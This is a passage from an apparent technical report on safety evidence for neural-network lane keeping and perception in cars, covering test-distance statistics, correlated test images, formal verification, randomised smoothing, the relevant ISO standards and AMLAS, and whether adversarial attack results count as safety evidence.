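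Ghalan and colleagues cite a similar estimate for motorways, where there is one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Showing an improvement at the 5 percent significance level would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres. Drivers would have about ten fatal accidents over that distance at the existing rate, so four or fewer in the test would be convincing evidence. Two billion kilometres would be enough if no fatal accident occurred.

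The choice of target determines whether road testing is feasible. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. Demonstrating this takes 3 million kilometres without an event. At 31 metres per second, the target is about 10⁻⁴ events per hour, some 11,000 times the York limit. The target and the York limit cover different events, but a manufacturer has to justify its target before it can claim that a test campaign was long enough.

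Perturbation tests can reduce the burden by concentrating on difficult conditions. The overall failure rate is

failures per hour = Σ (encounters per hour with condition i) × P(failure in condition i).

Suppose a car meets a guard-rail shadow inside its lane once every 100 hours. Even if the whole limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour were available for this one condition, the failure probability per encounter would have to be below one in a million. Demonstrating this takes 3 million varied encounters without a failure, which is plausible in a simulator but not on a test track. If the shadow appears ten times as often as assumed, the hourly failure rate is also ten times as high.

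The share of failures in a perturbation test is not the failure rate on the road, because difficult cases are more common in the test. AMLAS tells testers to collect such cases on purpose. To estimate the failure rate on the road, testers have to weight the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs in driving.

Dependence between frames is a further problem. LanEvil++ has 50,292 test images from 94 scenes, or about 535 per scene. If a shadow misleads a network in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. With N frames, m frames per scene and a correlation ρ between failures in the same scene, the effective number of independent trials is approximately

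N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The table shows what a network with no failures on these images would prove.

| Correlation ρ within a scene | Effective number of trials | 95% upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,292 | 0.006% |
| 0.01 | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 920 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 94 | 3.2% |

For a lasting shadow or a repaired crack, the correlation is probably high, so the images are closer to 94 independent trials than to 50,000. Adding new roads would therefore strengthen the evidence more than adding frames from the same roads. All 94 scenes also come from one simulator, and more scenes from it would not reveal an error they all share.

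Engineers need fewer tests if they know how a component behaves between the test points. The Porsche classifier compares each sound with a stored example of a dry road, so a small change in the measured features can change the result only slightly. Burton and colleagues report that this property considerably reduced the number of field tests, but left open what statistical performance the classifier had to demonstrate. A neural network can react much more abruptly to small changes, but for some networks a mathematical proof can show how they behave between the test points.

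### Proofs about every image in a set

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a mathematically defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. One common method, bound propagation, starts with a range for each input value and calculates the range of possible values in each layer of the network. If the output range lies within the safe limits, no input in the set can cause a failure.

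An attempt to prove a network robust can fail even when the network is robust. Suppose two neurons both equal s, and s lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a method that tracks only each neuron's range puts it anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods track how the neurons depend on each other or divide the set of inputs into smaller parts, which takes more computing time.

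In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied an exact verifier to a prototype network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 neurons and sorts grey images of 32 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicles, people and images with no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. For each correctly classified image, the team checked whether any permitted change could alter the network's answer. The table gives changes in brightness and noise on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The percentages for these two exclude 48 images whose analysis took too long overall.

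| Permitted change | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 per pixel | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise, which they relate to camera sensors, than to changes in brightness or contrast. However, the verifier searched for the worst combination of 1,024 separate pixel changes, so the counterexamples are what this report calls adversarial inputs. In the linear example from the section on attacks, the worst change to 1,024 values has about 26 times the effect of typical random noise of the same strength. The results therefore do not show that sensor noise is more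 dangerous than a change in brightness.

The brightness proofs do not cover glare that saturates both paint and asphalt, because the verifier adds the same amount to every pixel without capping values at white.

Each proof also covers infinitely many versions of a single image, but not the next image the camera takes, so testers still face the statistical problem of choosing enough independent scenes. Size is another obstacle. The verifier had more than six hours for each question about the Airbus network, and LaneNet's colour input has 432 times as many values as that network's input. According to Paterson and colleagues, formal verification does not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) likewise calls the design of easily verified networks an open problem.

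### Proofs about steering

Ghalan and colleagues come closer to lane keeping. For each of two simulated roads, they trained one network on clear images and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and produced steering commands directly. To describe a disturbance with a single number, the team rendered a clear and a disturbed image from the same position and blended them:

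x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The verifier then calculated how far the steering could change for any s. To decide how much change was acceptable, the team started from the 0.668 metres of clearance between the car and each lane line. A constant error Δδ in the front-wheel angle moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by

v²T²Δδ/(2L)

in a time T. At their speed of 8.9 metres per second, the clearance allows an error of 0.84 degrees, which corresponds to a T of about 1.85 seconds. They fitted T to driving results on one road and used it unchanged on the other. At 31 metres per second, the same T would allow only 0.07 degrees, so a proof obtained at low speed does not carry over to a motorway.

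The method identified conditions in which a network trained on clear images would fail, without requiring anyone to drive in them. It also showed that one network responded worst at an intermediate disturbance strength, so that network would have passed a test using only clear and fully disturbed images. Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence of failures between test cases as preliminary.

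They also point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to test by driving. This overstates how much testing the proof avoids, because fog does not change independently every few metres and checking each image separately takes only 1,330 runs of the network. More importantly, the proof covers every strength between those ten.

But an intermediate blend leaves distant markings more visible than thinner fog would. Suppose the full fog leaves 10 percent of a marking's contrast at 40 metres. An equal blend with the clear image then leaves 55 percent, while real fog of half the density leaves 32 percent. At 10 metres the two are close, at 78 and 75 percent. A network that relies on distant markings could therefore pass the proof and fail in real fog. The team left out rain because the simulator renders it randomly, and two fixed images cannot represent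 that randomness.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a larger network from Audi that calculates the next point on the car's path and its orientation there. They wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left", but nobody can define "the road bends right" as a set of pixel values. They therefore trained a small additional network to recognise such bends from the activations of neurons near the output, and verified only the layers after those neurons.

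This made the problem small enough to solve, and they proved the statement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight-ahead steering direction in a right-hand bend, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. The unproved statement matters more for a lane-centring system, because a car that goes straight in a bend leaves its lane.

Even the successful proof depends on two assumptions. The additional network must recognise every right-hand bend, since the proof does not cover bends that the network misses. The neuron values must also stay within the range seen in training, where the data came from one section of a German motorway. Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the values while the car drives and warns when one falls outside this range. The safety case then needs evidence of how often the warning occurs and what the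 car does after it.

No proof of this kind exists for a full-size lane detector, although *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) proposes a method for networks that find individual points in an image, as keypoint lane detectors do. A manufacturer could instead verify a simpler program that checks the network's output. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a monitor that uses conventional image processing to check openpilot's lane lines. In most cases, the monitor accepted good lines and rejected bad ones. The paper argues that such a monitor is much closer to being verifiable than the network, but proving that the program matches its specification would not show that its rules suit every road.

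### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also gives a guarantee about a set of images, but it relies on sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies and returns the classifier's most common answer. The guarantee holds within the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p) that Bond and Lingg used, where p is now a lower confidence limit on the share of noisy copies that give that answer. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) extends the method to segmentation.

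The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) emphasises. However, it needs many samples. If all n noisy copies agree and the permitted probability of a false certificate is α, then p = α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, 100 copies give a radius of 1.5σ, 10,000 give 3.2σ and 100,000 give 3.8σ. A thousand times as many samples increase the radius only about 2.5 times. At 300 frames per second, a network such as UltraFast would need 33 seconds to process 10,000 copies of one image.

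The speed of smoothing matters in the car as well as in the laboratory, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed answer, not the original network's. Even with 100 copies per image, a 20-frame-per-second camera would require 2,000 network runs per second. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes computation time as the main weakness of smoothing.

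The set of images a certificate covers is also a poor match for many road conditions. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing covers all changes up to a certain Euclidean distance, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. Fog or a long shadow changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, so it usually lies far outside that distance. If a safety case includes certificates for 1,000 images at α = 0.001, it should allow for about one of them being false. A formal proof has no such sampling error, but the network has to be small enough to verify.

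### What the standards ask for

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) states that ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, does not explicitly mention neural networks. According to Burton and colleagues, the standard assesses software qualitatively and sets no statistical failure rate for a trained network.

As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, requires further risk assessment if a hazard could injure someone and people cannot always control it. The manufacturer then defines an acceptable level of remaining risk and derives measurable targets for simulation, test-track and road tests. Robustness results can be evidence that the system meets those targets.

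ISO 26262 and SOTIF can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed software that decides whether a car is on a motorway where hands-off driving is allowed. They assigned it no safety integrity level under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but under SOTIF they concluded that a wrong decision could cause a collision and that the software needed further assessment. A low rating under ISO 26262 therefore does not justify skipping perturbation tests.

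One sample robustness requirement limits the software's loss of accuracy to less than 1 percent under GPS errors of up to 5 metres, blurred or noisy images, and light to moderate rain or fog. Only the GPS condition is testable as written, because the requirement doesn't quantify the blur, noise or weather.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the other two standards for AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, lists the main requirements. Every test needs pass and fail criteria, and the tests must cover the specified range of inputs. Engineers must test both the AI components and the complete AI system, and assess differences between the development computer and the one in the car. If the system meets its requirements only for some inputs, they must report this to the team responsible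 for the whole vehicle.

The specification does not supply the safety target. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the specification assumes engineers have already completed the safety analysis of the whole system. Abbaspour and colleagues add that it also requires engineers to monitor the AI system after release and have it approved again if it is modified.

AMLAS is a published method, not a standard, but it is more specific about robustness. It requires at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement, with experts choosing the ranges of weather, light and other conditions. The verification data must be independent of development. Engineers who use formal verification must also justify that the mathematical property represents the safety requirement in the real environment.

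Hawkins, who helped develop AMLAS, applies this approach to a traffic-sign detector. The detector must achieve a mean average precision of 0.90 across six conditions, including rain, fog and glare at four levels each. The conditions can combine in 1,728 ways, which makes 74,304 cases across 43 types of sign. That is more than the number of images in the dataset, which has about 52,000. Some combinations may be impossible, but covering the rest requires either many artificial images or a justified selection.

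The example meets its fog requirement up to a haze level of 0.5, which has to be converted to a visibility in real fog. If level 0.5 removes half the contrast of a sign 80 metres away, it corresponds to fog with a visibility of about 350 metres. With a visibility of 100 metres, the same sign would keep only 9 percent of its contrast. Passing at level 0.5 would then cover light fog but not dense fog, and the safety case would have to exclude dense fog from the ODD.

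Hawkins also requires people outside the development team to create the verification data. This helps, but the perturbations are still not independent, because the example uses artificial weather both to fill gaps in the development data and to create difficult verification images.

A safety case that follows the ISO standards does not replace vehicle approval under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, or UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance.

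### Whether attacks count as safety evidence

Safety engineers disagree about what adversarial results contribute to a safety case. Some argue that these results belong to cybersecurity, which has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. An attack has no natural failure rate, so engineers cannot calculate a car's failures per hour from an attack success rate of 97.5 percent on patched roads. The cybersecurity standard instead uses threat analysis and risk assessment to rate an attack's possible harm and feasibility. For example, Pavlitska and colleagues rate a sticker that hides a vehicle from the network as a high risk, because it could cause a crash and the attacker only has to get close to the vehicle.

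Experiments with small optimised changes support keeping the two fields apart. Random noise or a random memory fault almost never reproduces such a change, and the 2024 LanEvil study found that adversarial training made lane detectors slightly worse on shadows and other environmental illusions. Defending against tiny pixel changes may therefore do little for ordinary road safety.

The opposing view is that an attack is an efficient worst-case test. Its search can find a weakness that random testing would miss for years, and a fault or an unusual road might trigger the same weakness. Pavlitska and colleagues hold this view and propose analysing safety and security together, since sensitivity to perturbations can cause accidents with or without an attacker. The strongest support is Lou and colleagues' attack on online maps, which exploited an error that the networks also made at ordinary forks.

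A combined analysis still has to treat the probability of an attack differently from that of naturally occurring inputs. Pavlitska and colleagues apply ISO 26262's exposure rating to crafted inputs as well, but this is hard to justify because the frequency of an attack can change suddenly when someone publishes a method.

A pattern of tiny pixel changes is mainly a security concern, while a patch that resembles a road repair, or a shadow with bright gaps, also raises a safety concern because similar things occur by chance. In either case, a successful attack disproves any claim that the network is safe for every input in the tested set, but a failed attack proves much less because a better search might succeed. Only a formal proof can establish that claim for both security and safety, because it shows that the set contains no failures for an attack or a fault to trigger.

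Where no proof is possible, testers can measure how much an attack depends on its exact pattern. After finding a harmful road patch, they could generate 3,000 random repair patches of similar size and brightness and drive the simulated car over each one. If none caused a lane departure, the failure probability per patch would be below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. That would suggest the attack depends on its exact pattern, but it would not meet a strict safety target. For a car that passes ten such repairs an hour, the upper limit would still be one lane departure every 100 hours.
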